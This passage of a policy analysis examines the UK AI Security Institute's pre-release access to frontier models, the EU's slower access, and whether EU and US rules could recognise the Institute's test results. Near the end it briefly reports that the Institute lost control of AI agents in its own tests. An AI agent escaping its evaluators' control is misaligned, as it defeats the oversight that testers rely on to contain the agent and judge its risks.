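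The Institute also got access to at least one important model before the EU did. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, gained access in September, three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had to negotiate for it.

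This is only weak evidence that voluntary access works better than legal powers. ENISA is not the AI Office, and Anthropic had not put Mythos 5 on general sale in the EU, so the Commission may have had no power to demand it. The British advantage was also short-lived. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the Institute.

The EU may rely increasingly on evaluators it does not employ. The AI Office plans an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations like METR's at Anthropic. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists basic open questions, including who should qualify, what they should see, and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay their reports. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. If the EU adopted that proposal, its officials could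 watch a model during training, when the Institute often has no access.

The claim is wrong about the American federal government, which has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the White House wanted American tests to come first, and developers are much more reluctant to disappoint the White House than to disappoint Britain.

### Whether other governments recognise the Institute's results

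Mutual recognition means one government accepts another's test results, so a company does not have to repeat the test. Governments do this for many ordinary products, but none of the three legal systems gives the Institute's results on frontier AI any formal status.

The nearest thing to a diplomatic basis is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, leaders representing Britain, the EU, the United States and eight other countries affirmed the importance of coordination, but that does not oblige anyone to accept a foreign test.

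California and New York can accept only federal rules in place of their own, and only for incident reporting. A developer would have to mention the Institute's tests when it disclosed how far outside evaluators took part, but the tests would not change its duties.

The UK AI Security Institute's work could be used under the EU code in three ways. Signatories must take account of relevant information from bodies that the AI Office endorses for the purpose, and the code names the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which the UK Institute belongs, as an example. Signatories must also give the AI Office any available reports from the outside evaluators they used. The Institute could itself be one of those evaluators, because evaluators need expertise, good security and independence from the developer, and the code does not exclude foreign government bodies.

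The last opening could change the developer's incentives. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators will assume a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. If a test by the Institute counted as the outside evaluation that the code requires, allowing it would help the developer qualify for that assumption. Britain would still have no right of access, but a developer that refused the Institute would have to find another qualified evaluator in time for the launch.

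Recognition would suit the Institute's existing role, because an evaluator under the code reports what a model can do and the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable.

But the Institute would have to work differently. A few days with a model before launch would fall well short of the 20 business days the code gives as an example, and the AI Office might reasonably ask whether a body that had lost control of agents in its own tests met the security standard. The Institute's findings could also go to a foreign regulator with the power to act on them, which might make developers less candid.
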